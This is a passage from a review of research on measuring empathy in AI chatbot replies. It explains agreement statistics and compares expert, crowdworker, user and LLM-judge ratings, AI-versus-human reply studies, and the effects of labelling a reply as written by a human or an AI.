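They agree on 84 replies, which sounds good. But if each had handed out 90 "empathic" labels at random, they would both have said "empathic" about 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both "not empathic" about 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Chance alone would give 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

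κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa for these raters is close to 0 because they disagree about which replies to reject, and those are the replies that matter most. Each rater rejected ten replies, but they agreed on only two of them.

Kappa also depends on the mix of replies. If both raters had split the batch evenly between the two labels, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68. A test set therefore needs plenty of poor replies, and anyone reporting kappa should also report how often the raters used each label.

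Most empathy questions use a scale, on which 4 against 5 is a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. Weighted kappa allows for this. In the usual version, the penalty grows with the square of the distance, so a gap of four points is penalised sixteen times as heavily as a gap of one. Weighted kappa also falls when one rater is consistently more generous than another. If an expert gives four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a lay rater gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, their weighted kappa is only 0.71, even though they ranked the replies identically. Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation serve a similar purpose for larger groups of raters, and both reach 1 when agreement is perfect.

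High agreement doesn't make the raters right. Two people who simply looked for the words "I'm sorry" would have a kappa of 1.

### Experts, crowdworkers and an LLM judge

In a 2026 *Nature Machine Intelligence* study of the four frameworks, Kumar and colleagues compared three kinds of observer. They used 200 text conversations, 50 for each framework, in which one party described a problem and a person tried to help. For each of the three older frameworks, they drew ten conversations from the top quarter of earlier scores, ten from the bottom quarter and thirty from the middle half to cover a range of scores. According to Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy*, the problems ranged from socially awkward incidents to self-harm.

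Three experts in communication each gave 1,050 marks, answering every question in the relevant framework. Three LLMs (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) did the same, with instructions that included a short account of empathic communication and three examples that experts had already scored. The comparison also used 2,844 marks from crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay. For the three older frameworks, these marks came from the original studies. The LLMs agreed well enough with each other (median alpha 0.60) that Kumar and colleagues used only Gemini's marks in the main analysis.

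Across the 21 questions, the median weighted kappa was 0.58 between one expert and another, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.20 for the crowd, but the results for individual questions yield 0.33.) The medians hide large differences between questions:

| Question | Experts with each other | Experts and LLM | Experts and crowd |
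|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Demonstrating understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Advice and exploratory questions are easy to score because a rater can point to the suggestion or question in the text. For "interpretations", raters have to decide what counts as conveying an understanding. In one conversation about loneliness, the experts gave weak credit for "Being alone is difficult" because it paraphrased the person's situation. The crowdworker gave full credit and cited a different sentence, in which the helper mentioned reconnecting with an old friend. One could argue that this sentence shows understanding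 through shared experience, but the wording of the rating question doesn't make clear whether that counts.

The experts' figure for interpretations is low because one expert agreed much less with the other two than they did with each other. Those two reached 0.62 together, but only 0.26 and 0.29 with the third. They probably read the question the same way, while the third read it differently. A team that found this pattern in its own data could resolve the difference in a short meeting and rewrite the question.

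Gemini tended to agree more with the experts on questions where the experts agreed more with each other. Across the 21 questions, the experts' agreement with each other correlated .67 with their agreement with Gemini, but only .17 with their agreement with the crowd. Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, concludes in Kellogg Insight's *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026) that "LLMs as a judge are only as reliable as the framework is." The same limit applies to the better models that have appeared since.

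The crowdworkers gave higher average marks than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. They found strong interpretations in 50% of the EPITOME conversations, while the experts found them in 20%. In 48% of the cases where the experts judged a Lend an Ear reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker credited it with validation or understanding. For example, the experts thought the reply "Yea, we all wish things were different" dismissed the person's trouble by treating it as something everyone has. Four crowdworkers put the same reply in four different categories, three of them favourable. Brief training doesn't seem to solve the problem, since the EPITOME raters had received up to an hour of it. Kumar and colleagues suspect that lay raters give credit to replies that are clearly meant to help.

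Still, lay people do notice the difference between good and bad replies, as their choices between pairs of conversations showed in the coaching experiment by Kumar and colleagues. Part of the crowd's low kappa must come from generous scoring, which lowers kappa even when raters rank the replies correctly. Developers who rely on lay raters would probably do better to ask which of two replies is more empathic than to ask for marks out of five.

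Gemini's 0.60 was slightly easier to reach than the experts' 0.58, because its scores were compared with the median of three experts, which smooths out individual quirks, while each expert's scores were compared with those of one other expert. Gemini had also seen examples with expert scores. The three experts co-wrote the paper, and one had trained with another. They had little preparation for the rating, so their agreement is a low standard to match. Trained coders have reached an alpha of 0.73 with a different scheme for rating comforting messages.

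Two gaps matter more to a chatbot developer. Gemini's worst result was on dismissing emotions, at 0.17, so developers can't assume that a judge with a good median will catch hurtful replies. Also, people wrote all the supportive replies in the study. Chatbots write fluent, validating paragraphs far more consistently than people do, and a judge that can tell a clumsy human reply from a skilled one may be much worse at distinguishing between two polished replies.

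The choice of statistic can also mislead. Researchers who test LLM judges often treat the experts' median mark as the correct answer and report an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms. The experts themselves had a higher average F1 on EPITOME (63.9) than on Perceived Empathy (32.0), but their average weighted kappa was lower on EPITOME (0.46) than on Perceived Empathy (0.60). EPITOME has three possible marks and Perceived Empathy has seven, and F1 counts a 5 instead of a 6 as a full error.

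### Users rating their own conversations

In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) asked users to rate the chatbots' replies. They recruited employees of a large technology company and randomly assigned each to one of four chatbots built on 2023-era models: GPT-4, GPT-4 with instructions to be more empathic, Llama 2, and GPT-3.5 with an added step that tracked the user's intentions. Participants had at least five conversations over about four weeks, using their chatbot whenever they wanted help. Of the 151 who started, 109 finished, supplying 695 conversations. About 44% of the conversations were information tasks such as writing, 30% were about personal issues and 26% were about issues at work.

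After each conversation, participants rated each of the chatbot's replies from "very poor" (1) to "very good" (5), both for empathy overall and on seven dimensions. They could mark a dimension as not applicable. They then rated the whole conversation on the same seven dimensions. These describe behaviour that users can observe, so raters don't have to guess whether the chatbot feels anything.

| Dimension | The chatbot shows that it can | A participant's complaint |
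|---|---|---|
| Affective understanding | Recognise the user's feelings | Told that seven suggestions were overwhelming, it apologised and sent three more |
| Cognitive understanding | Grasp the user's viewpoint and goals | It took four rounds of feedback to get a detailed training plan |
| Response appropriateness | Adapt, including when to advise | It pushed one solution while the user kept returning to feelings |
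| Prosocial expression | Express concern and a wish to help | It met guilt over suing a sister with a stock refusal and a referral |
| Interest | Show curiosity about the user's experience | It gave a general answer to a personal question |
| Contextual understanding | Take account of the user's circumstances | It offered generic tips to someone who felt depressed |
| Relational continuity | Recall and use earlier details | Asked for a short blurb, it twice wrote five paragraphs |

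Users rated the seven dimensions almost as if they were one. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items in a questionnaire vary together (1 is the maximum), was 0.94 for ratings of whole conversations and 0.96 for ratings of single replies. Perhaps the qualities really do occur together, or perhaps users form one impression and rate all seven dimensions to match. However, in 8.4% of the single replies to which all seven dimensions applied, the user gave a good mark on one dimension and a poor mark on another. A developer who wants one figure for a conversation can therefore average the seven ratings and lose little information, but someone trying to find out what went wrong should look at individual replies.

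Conversations with at least one poor mark got much lower overall ratings, by 1.14 standard deviations (Cohen's d). With other factors held constant, the gap was about two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale. Suh and colleagues conclude that a momentary breakdown can drag down the whole impression. This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because some conversations in the "poor" group had many bad replies. The same person also gave both ratings within minutes, so an irritated user would have lowered both. An experiment that inserted one bad reply at random would test whether a single breakdown has this effect.

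The written comments show what observers miss. One participant, who wanted to adopt a kinder and firmer style of leadership, opened with "simple steps to adopt" and got advice on adopting a child. The same person marked another reply down for not including videos but had never told the chatbot they wanted any, so an observer with the transcript would have had no reason to deduct marks. Another participant, worried about a dog, felt heard because the chatbot remembered a remark about shorter walks.

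Suh and colleagues then tested whether an LLM judge could predict the users' ratings. They gave GPT-4o the seven definitions and 672 of the conversations that they could anonymise. Its answer matched the user's rating, on a five-level scale, 48.7% of the time. A program that always answered "very good" would have scored 46.7%, because users gave 314 conversations that rating. The judge came within one level of the user's rating 96% of the time, but always answering "good" would have achieved 97%, because users rated only 20 conversations "poor" or "very poor".

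The judge's scores did track the users' ratings somewhat, with a rank correlation of .37. The judge correctly identified an average of 28.6% of the conversations at each of the five rating levels, whereas giving every conversation the same rating would average 20%. That may be enough to compare two chatbots over thousands of conversations, but it is far too little to tell how a particular user felt. The participants also viewed AI unusually favorably, and people who disliked their chatbot may have been among the 42 who dropped out.

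### A standard questionnaire for users

Researchers who want users' ratings but don't want to write their own questions increasingly use the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS), which Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues published in 2024. Users rate their agreement with ten statements on a slider from 0 to 100. Six statements concern emotional responsiveness and four concern understanding and trust. *Watching AI Think* (2026), a study of chatbots that display their reasoning, used items such as "The chatbot seemed emotionally intelligent" and "The chatbot understood my intentions". It also asked participants to explain their scores, which is sensible because much of a user's reasoning never appears in the transcript.

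The item "I trusted the chatbot" isn't specific to empathy, because a user might equally trust a calculator. "The chatbot expressed emotions" could give a better score to a system that claims feelings it doesn't have. Concannon and Tomalin expect such claims to backfire, because users know they are false. Their example is a chatbot that recommends chamomile tea and says the tea helps it sleep.

In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026) used PETS as its designers intended. Fifty-two students in Singapore spent five days chatting with ChatGPT as a friend and five days keeping a journal, in random order, and completed the scale after each. They rated the technology as more empathic after chatting. Since journaling involves no chatbot, the experiment shows that contact with ChatGPT raises the score, but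 not whether ChatGPT is more empathic than another system.

In *Quality, Empathy, and Readability of AI Chatbot Responses to the Survivorship Needs* (Jafarnia, Haff and colleagues, 2026), observers filled in the scale instead. Two medical students who co-wrote the paper stood in for patients and scored 75 chatbot answers to questions that young people with melanoma might ask. But a medical student who reads about someone else's cancer can't say whether a patient would have trusted the answer, and validating a questionnaire with users doesn't validate it for other raters. The team averaged the two students' scores and calculated no agreement statistic, arguing that two raters would give an unstable estimate. Readers therefore can't judge how much the scores depend on who gave them. The results also show identical empathy averages and standard deviations for Copilot and Gemini on four of the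 five questions, which looks like a copying error.

### When participants and observers reach different verdicts

Kumar and colleagues could compare observers' ratings with recipients' ratings for one framework, because the people who described their problems in the Perceived Empathy data had also rated the replies. On the six items that both groups answered, experts' agreement with recipients had a median kappa of only 0.11, compared with 0.33 for crowdworkers. Ordinary readers may know better than experts what makes people feel understood. But crowdworkers may also have agreed more with recipients only because both groups rate generously, since weighted kappa rewards raters who share the same leniency. Kumar and colleagues raise this second explanation, and their results don't rule it out.

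*The Illusion of Empathy* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2024) found a wider gap in 155 conversations about news articles, 96 of them between a person and a chatbot. Each user rated from 1 to 7 whether their partner had "genuine empathy", and GPT-4o rated the same partners from the transcript. The two sets of ratings correlated at .07 overall and .06 for chatbots. With so few conversations, the true correlation for chatbots could be as high as about .25, but even that would be weak. GPT-4o still agreed with users that the chatbots were less empathic than the human partners on average, so a judge can get a difference between groups right even when its ratings of individual conversations are almost unrelated to users' ratings.

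The word "genuine" probably accounts for some of the gap. Users saw a label on the chatbot's turns, and a user who thinks no machine can have genuine empathy will give it a low mark however well it writes. GPT-4o didn't have the label, although it correctly identified which partners were chatbots 61% of the time. Concannon and Tomalin warn that asking whether a system "understands" feelings is ambiguous in the same way, because some raters will judge the wording of its replies and others will judge whether a machine can understand feelings at all.

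*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) reports that some users saw empathy where observers did not. The researchers built versions of a chatbot that coaches people to exercise more, one of them deliberately unempathetic. Some participants rated that version the most empathic, although the researchers found its lack of empathy "abundantly clear". When an LLM scored 237 of the conversations, the unempathetic version came out significantly lower on all three dimensions it rated. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the gap between experts and non-experts. That explanation works for expressed empathy, since the LLM's scores confirm that the versions differed in wording. But participants can't be mistaken about the empathy they perceive, and a brisk coach who gives someone a plan they can follow may well leave that person feeling understood.

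Recipients and outside judges agree only loosely on how empathetic a chatbot's replies are, as also happens in psychotherapy. In both settings, it would be a mistake to treat either group's ratings as a faulty measurement of the other's.

### Older automatic detectors

A detector trained on human labels is fast and always gives the same text the same score, but it can apply only the patterns in its training data. Liu and colleagues ran several detectors on their conversations. One, which detects EPITOME's emotional reactions (signs of warmth or concern), scored the chatbots above the human partners, although users felt the humans were more empathetic. Scores from another, which detects interpretations, had a weak positive correlation with users' ratings of humans (.16) and a negative one with their ratings of chatbots (−.19). The team also trained a model on conversations between people,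 and its scores showed no difference between chatbots and humans.

Shehab, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and empathy of AI-based conversational chatbots in response to temporomandibular dysfunction*, tested an empathy detector on medical answers. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on about 10,000 exchanges from online mental health forums labelled with EPITOME. They then used it to score 42 chatbot answers about jaw disorders, sentence by sentence, and compared its scores with those of eight dental specialists who used the same scale from 0 to 2. The detector matched the specialists on two of the three answers they rated highly empathetic, but on only 4 of the 28 they rated moderately empathetic. It scored most of the others 0.

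Its scores suggest why. It gave full marks to a sentence that began "I'm sorry to hear about your TMD diagnosis", and none to one that acknowledged that the condition "can be frustrating" before reassuring the patient about treatment. Forum users who sympathise tend to say so outright, whereas an answer about jaw pain may show consideration by explaining things gently. The specialists are also an imperfect standard, because they had no practice session, their intraclass correlation was 0.62, and their expertise is in teeth and jaws. "Expert ratings" can refer to expertise in the user's problem or in supportive communication, and papers don't always make clear which kind the score requires.

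### Matching the rater to the purpose

Users are the right people to rate perceived empathy, and only they can say whether a reply suited their situation. Their ratings work best in a randomised comparison, with enough people using each version of the chatbot for strict and generous users to balance out. Users could give one overall rating, flag any reply that went wrong and answer an open question about what they had hoped for. This would capture most of what SENSE-7 found with seven scales.

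Communication experts are most useful early on. Three of them scoring 50 conversations can show which questions are clear, and their agreement on each question is then the benchmark for any cheaper rater. A single kappa for a whole framework is little help in judging which questions are clear, because the kappas for advice and interpretations differ so much. Lay observers are better suited to choosing between two replies, or to telling a team how its chatbot comes across to people unfamiliar with EPITOME.

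An LLM judge makes sense when there are too many conversations for people to read, such as when checking whether an update has made a chatbot ask fewer questions or give more unsolicited advice. The developer should first compare the judge's ratings with experts' ratings on each rating question, using a sample of that chatbot's replies that includes enough bad ones. The developer should repeat this check whenever the judge, its instructions or the chatbot changes. Older detectors are still useful for reproducing earlier results, but they need the same check before being used in new work and, based on the evidence so far, many would fail it.

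## Comparing AI replies with human ones

In a typical comparison, researchers collect one human reply and one chatbot reply to a message from someone in difficulty, then ask raters to score both without knowing who wrote which. The best-known example is a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues. They took 195 questions that physicians had answered for free on AskDocs, a Reddit forum, and had ChatGPT answer them too. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review, reports that clinicians judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians' answers. The clinicians preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of their evaluations.

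Many teams have since run similar comparisons. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15 such studies in healthcare from 2023 and 2024. Chatbots scored significantly higher for empathy in 13 of them. Clinicians scored higher in the other two, both about skin conditions.

### What a difference of 0.87 means

These studies used different scales, so Howcroft and colleagues converted the results to a common unit, the standardized mean difference:

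SMD = (mean score of AI replies − mean score of human replies) / standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their average. In the thirteen studies with enough data to pool, AI replies scored 0.87 standard deviations higher than human ones (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), which Howcroft and colleagues put at roughly two points on a ten-point scale. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, the average chatbot reply scores higher than about 81% of human replies, and a random chatbot reply would outscore a random human one about 73% of the time.

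The gap looks smaller in research that isn't limited to medicine. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review by Ong, Goldenberg, Inzlicht and Perry, pooled 19 results. All of them favoured AI, with an average difference of 0.54, as Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) report in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*. By the same arithmetic, the AI reply would be rated higher in about 65% of random pairs.

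The medical result has several weaknesses. Raters saw only text, so they couldn't consider a physician's voice, face or silences. Clinicians, students, members of the public or patients stood in for the person who had asked. Only one of the 15 studies used a validated questionnaire, and most of the others used a single question of their own. One asked "How empathetic or friendly is the response?", so a cheerful reply that misunderstood the patient would score well. Howcroft and colleagues rated the risk of bias as serious in six studies and moderate in nine. In two of those six, a human expert had checked the chatbot's replies and blocked unsafe ones. The pooled studies tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Newer models may well write better replies, but the pooled figure doesn't cover them.

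The human writers may also have been at a disadvantage. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (2025), Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall had eleven research assistants code a sample of the AskDocs replies without knowing who had written them. On a scale from 1 to 3 for seeming rushed, the physicians' replies averaged 2.42 and ChatGPT's 1.11, the largest difference among the 13 features coded. In a plastic surgery study included in Howcroft and colleagues' review, ChatGPT wrote both full and brief answers. Medical students rated the full answers as more empathic than those of surgeons and their colleagues, but the ratings for the brief answers did not differ significantly from those for the clinicians' answers.

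Time pressure on human writers doesn't fully explain why raters prefer AI replies. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 people, in which raters found AI replies more compassionate even than those of trained crisis responders. Reply length doesn't fully explain the preference either. Gueorguieva and colleagues hired writers with a background in psychology, whose replies averaged 234 words, as many as GPT-4 Turbo's and more than those of two other models. Raters still found the replies from all three models more empathic.

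A team comparing its own chatbot with people should therefore give the human writers the same instructions as the chatbot and enough time to reply. It should compare the chatbot's replies with both typical and strong human ones, because a chatbot that beats tired volunteers may not beat someone skilled at emotional support.

### The wording behind the ratings

The coding by Ruben and colleagues suggests what raters were responding to. ChatGPT's replies scored higher than the physicians' on personalised listening (2.41 against 1.56 out of 3), encouraging follow-up (2.71 against 1.61), and validating feelings or expressing concern (1.81 against 1.19). Both sets of replies contained the same amount of medical jargon.

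A higher score on these features doesn't always mean a more helpful answer. One question came from a 28-year-old whose cardiologist suspected a narrowed aorta. The patient had read that people who don't get treatment in infancy live to 35 on average, and was "freaking out". The physician explained that the figure describes people who never get treated, wrote "YOU are not a statistic", and said the patient's chances were good. ChatGPT said that anxiety was understandable, explained the condition, and advised trusting the healthcare team and perhaps seeing a mental health professional, but it didn't mention the life expectancy figure.

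Gueorguieva and colleagues defined ten "tactics" of supportive wording that a reader can point to in a text: expressing one's own feelings, encouraging the person (which they call empowerment), validating, giving information, paraphrasing, reappraising (suggesting another way to see the situation), disclosing a similar experience, advising, offering assistance and asking questions. In their first study, people marked the tactics phrase by phrase in 290 human and 303 LLM replies to 101 Reddit posts. In the second, an LLM marked them in 1,000 more human replies and 2,962 replies from newer models. These human replies were the top-rated Reddit comments of at least 100 words.

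The models used much the same tactics in much the same order. A typical reply may open with an expression of feeling, such as "I'm really sorry to hear that". Paraphrase and validation follow in any order, sometimes with an encouraging remark after them. The reply then gives advice and information, with more paraphrase to connect them to the person's situation. Longer replies alternate between reassurance and further advice. The invented planning reply to the person who missed the promotion starts this way, with an expression of sympathy, an acknowledgment of the humiliation, firm reassurance that applying wasn't stupid, and a suggestion to talk to the manager.

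Gueorguieva and colleagues wrote this sequence as a formal pattern and counted how many replies matched it, and how much of each matching reply it covered:

| Writers | Replies that match | Share of a matching reply covered |
|---|---|---|
| *First study* | | |
| People with a psychology background | 40% | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 | 90% | 92% |
| *Second study* | | |
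| Reddit commenters | 6% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3 | 60% | 81% |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much more varied human replies are than the models' replies. The team searched for a pattern that fitted the models' replies in the first study, and a similar search of human replies might have found one that fitted those better. Even so, the pattern matched most replies from newer models to posts that weren't used in the search. The pattern describes only the order of tactics, so two replies can fit it without sharing a sentence.

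None of the models in the first study disclosed a similar experience, while 17% of the hired writers did, as did 68% of the Reddit commenters in the second study. This omission is sensible, since the models have no experiences to disclose. Their lack of questions is harder to defend. The models in the first study asked questions in only between 1% and 11% of replies, which would lower their scores on a framework that rewards curiosity, such as EPITOME.

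Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the template explains the high ratings. This is plausible, because validation and paraphrase score well on many rating scales, but they didn't test it by giving the template to human writers or taking it away from models. Most comparisons also can't show how repetition affects users. A rater who reads a handful of replies may find the formula warm, but a user who gets it every evening for a month may stop believing it.

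*Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (Thornton, 2026) describes AI empathy as a synthesis of many people's supportive writing, analogous to the "wisdom of the crowd". This would explain the sameness of chatbot replies as well as their quality, because averaging would remove clumsiness along with much of what makes one person's reply different from another's. But averaging cancels only errors that point in different directions. If most people rush to give advice, a model that averaged their replies would do the same. Developers also train chatbots further on people's judgements of their replies, which probably pushes them towards a format that people like rather than a true average. Thornton doesn't think his account settles whether people should use such systems. He compares them to placebos and holds that even clear benefits may not justify using them.

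### Professionals, the public and an LLM judge

Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026), in *Empathy on Demand*, compared AI replies with those of ordinary people and mental health professionals. They asked all three groups for help with verbal harassment, using six social media comments that ranged from mild insults to wishes that someone would die. The 604 members of the public imagined advising a friend, and the 216 professionals imagined advising a patient. The AI replies came from four models from 2024. GPT-4o scored all 3,652 replies from 1 to 7 for perspective-taking, emotional validation and "action orientation" (helping the person do something about the harassment).

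In a second study, 431 people imagined receiving one of the comments and rated three replies to it, one each from GPT-4o, a professional and a member of the public. The two studies give very different impressions of how far AI was ahead:

| Quality | Scored by | AI | Professionals | Public | AI's lead over professionals (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective-taking | GPT-4o | 5.86 | 2.64 | 2.33 | 4.05 |
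| | People | 4.95 | 4.23 | 4.11 | 0.53 |
| Validation | GPT-4o | 5.92 | 2.44 | 2.60 | 4.67 |
| | People | 5.25 | 4.07 | 4.38 | 0.80 |
| Action orientation | GPT-4o | 6.82 | 2.74 | 3.37 | 4.67 |
| | People | 5.22 | 3.61 | 3.67 | 1.01 |

Cohen's d is another standardized difference, so a d of 4 would mean that the two groups' scores hardly overlap. Human readers' ratings showed no such separation. GPT-4o scored the human replies much lower than people did, and it was one of the four models that wrote the AI replies, so it may have favoured its own style. Its scores for AI replies barely varied, which makes the denominator small and d very large. People rated only a sample of the replies and answered different questions, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Even so, a d of 4 in this kind of comparison is a reason to check whether a model did the scoring.

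Even without the inflated figures, the human ratings favour AI. People felt more heard after GPT-4o's replies (5.43 out of 7) than after those of professionals (4.15) or the public (4.39). They also felt more able to cope (5.45, compared with 3.83 for professionals and 3.96 for the public). When they compared the replies directly, 68% preferred the AI one, rising to 81% for severe harassment. The results held after accounting for reply length, and among the 239 participants who had experienced online harassment themselves.

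The models' lead comes partly from suggesting more ways of coping, 5.6 per reply compared with 1.3 from people. Three-quarters of the public's suggestions involved avoidance, such as ignoring or blocking the harasser, compared with 56% of the professionals' and 35% of the models'. The models leaned towards reporting, confronting or seeking support. Nobody followed the advice, so the study didn't test whether it works, and blocking an anonymous abuser may be better than confronting one. The format, a single written reply to an unknown patient, also suits a chatbot better than a counsellor, who would normally find out more before giving advice. The human raters saw no significant difference between the professionals and the public on perspective-taking or action orientation, and they rated the professionals lower on validation. These ratings probably reflect the format more than the professionals'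 skill.

### Separating the text from the label

Blind ratings show which text people prefer, but chatbot users usually know they are talking to an AI. The source label, which tells readers whether a person or an AI wrote a reply, can also affect their ratings. To measure the effects of both the text and the label, researchers use a two-by-two design in which half the readers of each text are told a person wrote it and half are told an AI did.

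Ruben and colleagues did this with 65 of the AskDocs questions. Each of 1,454 US adults read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply's empathy from 1 to 5. The average ratings were:

| | Physician wrote it | ChatGPT wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader believed a physician wrote it** | 2.58 | 3.65 |
| **Reader believed a chatbot wrote it** | 2.33 | 3.30 |

Comparing scores across each row shows the effect of the text. ChatGPT's wording added 1.07 points when readers believed a physician had written it and 0.97 when they believed a chatbot had. Comparing scores down each column shows the effect of the label. Believing that a chatbot was the author lowered the scores of the physicians' replies by 0.25 points and of ChatGPT's by 0.35. The two text effects differ by only 0.10, which is well within chance, so the text and the label affected scores more or less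 independently, with no clear interaction between them. The effect of the text was about three times as large. Ratings of quality, trust and liking followed the same pattern.

The most realistic comparison is between correctly labeled replies, and there ChatGPT's still scored higher, 3.30 to 2.58. Ruben and colleagues also confirmed the original AskDocs result with lay raters instead of clinicians (d = 0.56). That figure comes from a test that pairs the two replies to each question, so it isn't directly comparable with the pooled 0.87.

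Ruben and colleagues kept only participants who passed three checks, one of which was to identify the reply's supposed author correctly. That left 978 people who believed a physician had written the reply, but only 476 who believed a chatbot had. If the groups started out equal, the checks excluded many more people from the chatbot groups, and those who remained may not have been typical. Reporting the results with and without such exclusions would show how much the exclusions affect them.

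Another approach is to hold the text constant and change only the label. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, the research that BFHU described, which covers nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the first study, participants wrote about a recent emotional experience, then waited a minute for a reply that they were told came from either an AI or another participant. An AI wrote every reply. People who believed a person had written it rated it as more empathic, with a d of 0.34. In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* (2025), Zhao, a doctoral student at Stanford, repeated that study with a newer model and 272 participants, and found a d of 0.47. The AI label lowered ratings in the replication, but both groups still gave the replies more than 8 out of 10 on average.

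The penalty also depends on what the reply expresses. Rubin and colleagues had the AI write replies that emphasised understanding, sharing the person's feelings, or caring. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the label made almost no difference to ratings of the understanding replies, but people rated the sharing and caring ones as more empathic when they believed a human had written them. The more participants suspected that an AI had helped with a supposedly human reply, the less empathic they found it.

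Labelling a text as human or AI doesn't always affect ratings this much. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked people to rate advice to someone facing a break-up, drawn from 50 human and 50 GPT-4 texts that earlier readers had found especially human-sounding. They told readers that a human or an AI had written the text, or told them nothing. In the first experiment, with 641 people, the AI texts scored higher for detecting the person's emotional state (4.08 against 3.56 out of 5) and for motivation to engage with the person (4.23 against 3.92), but no higher for seeming to share similar emotions or situations. None of the label's main effects reached the study's strict statistical threshold, although texts labelled as AI had the lowest average on every measure. A second experiment, with 500 people, also found only limited evidence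 of a bias against AI.

Festor's participants read advice meant for someone else, whereas Rubin's had written about their own lives and believed that someone had just spent a minute thinking about them. People have more reason to care who wrote a reply when it is addressed to them. This can't be the whole explanation, because Ruben's participants only imagined being the patient and the label still affected them. Still, the difference suggests that experiments with onlookers tend to underestimate how much a label matters to users.

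### Choosing who replies

In all these experiments, the researchers decided whose reply each participant would read, but Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. In the first three of their four studies, participants imagined situations such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. For each one, they picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", then read and rated a reply that really came from that source. In the fourth study, participants described six experiences of their own, chose a source for each, and received up to two replies written for them.

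| Study | Participants | Human replies | Chose the human | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 online | Written by five undergraduates | 57% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 students | Written by five undergraduates | 58% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 students | Selected for quality or written by crisis responders | 62% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 online | Written by strangers for each participant | 58% | 0.26 |

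Participants chose the human more often but rated the AI's replies higher for empathy and for making them feel heard. Wenger and colleagues call this the AI empathy choice paradox. The preference for humans was modest, and in the first study a quarter of the participants chose the AI most of the time. Being able to choose repeatedly without penalty may also have tempted people to try both decks, which would move the percentages towards 50. In a stricter test by Rubin and colleagues, people could get an AI reply immediately or a human one later, and many waited.

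The last column shows how much the result depends on the human writers. The undergraduates had each written 40 replies to imaginary people, which may have strained their sympathy. When the human replies were good, the AI's lead shrank by about three-quarters, to 0.18 on a seven-point scale, which is small. The third study also included happy events, so better writing may not account for all of the change.

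In all four studies, participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the person had. This was unexpected, since Perry argues that people value human empathy partly for the effort it takes. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Wenger says it is unclear whether people really perceived effort or answered as if the AI were human. Participants did rate a reply as more empathic when they thought more effort had gone into it. This link was stronger for human replies than for AI replies, so a person who visibly makes an effort can make up much of the difference in empathy ratings.

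Participants in these studies rated the AI only when they had chosen it, so people who didn't want the AI contributed few or no ratings of it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, avoided this problem by asking people which partner they wanted and then assigning one at random. Participants recalled a significant emotional experience and discussed it by text for five minutes with a human stranger or an AI, knowing which it was. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and 944 people remained in the combined analysis.

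Among people who had wanted the AI, those who got it rated their partner's empathy 0.72 points higher than those who got a person, and were more satisfied and more eager to continue. Among people who had wanted a person, empathy ratings were no higher for the AI than for the human, although those who got the AI were somewhat more satisfied with the conversation. An LLM judge rated the AI's replies as equally empathic whether or not the user had wanted the AI, so the difference seems to come from how people received the replies.

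Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people a partner but not a preference, so the experiment doesn't quite show that choosing the AI is what makes it better, as the paper's title suggests. People who chose the AI may simply have been people who like AI. The group that wanted a human was also smaller, with 328 people against 616, so a modest advantage for AI could have gone undetected in that group. The finding still limits what earlier comparisons can support, because a chatbot's average lead may come mostly from people who were already inclined to use one.

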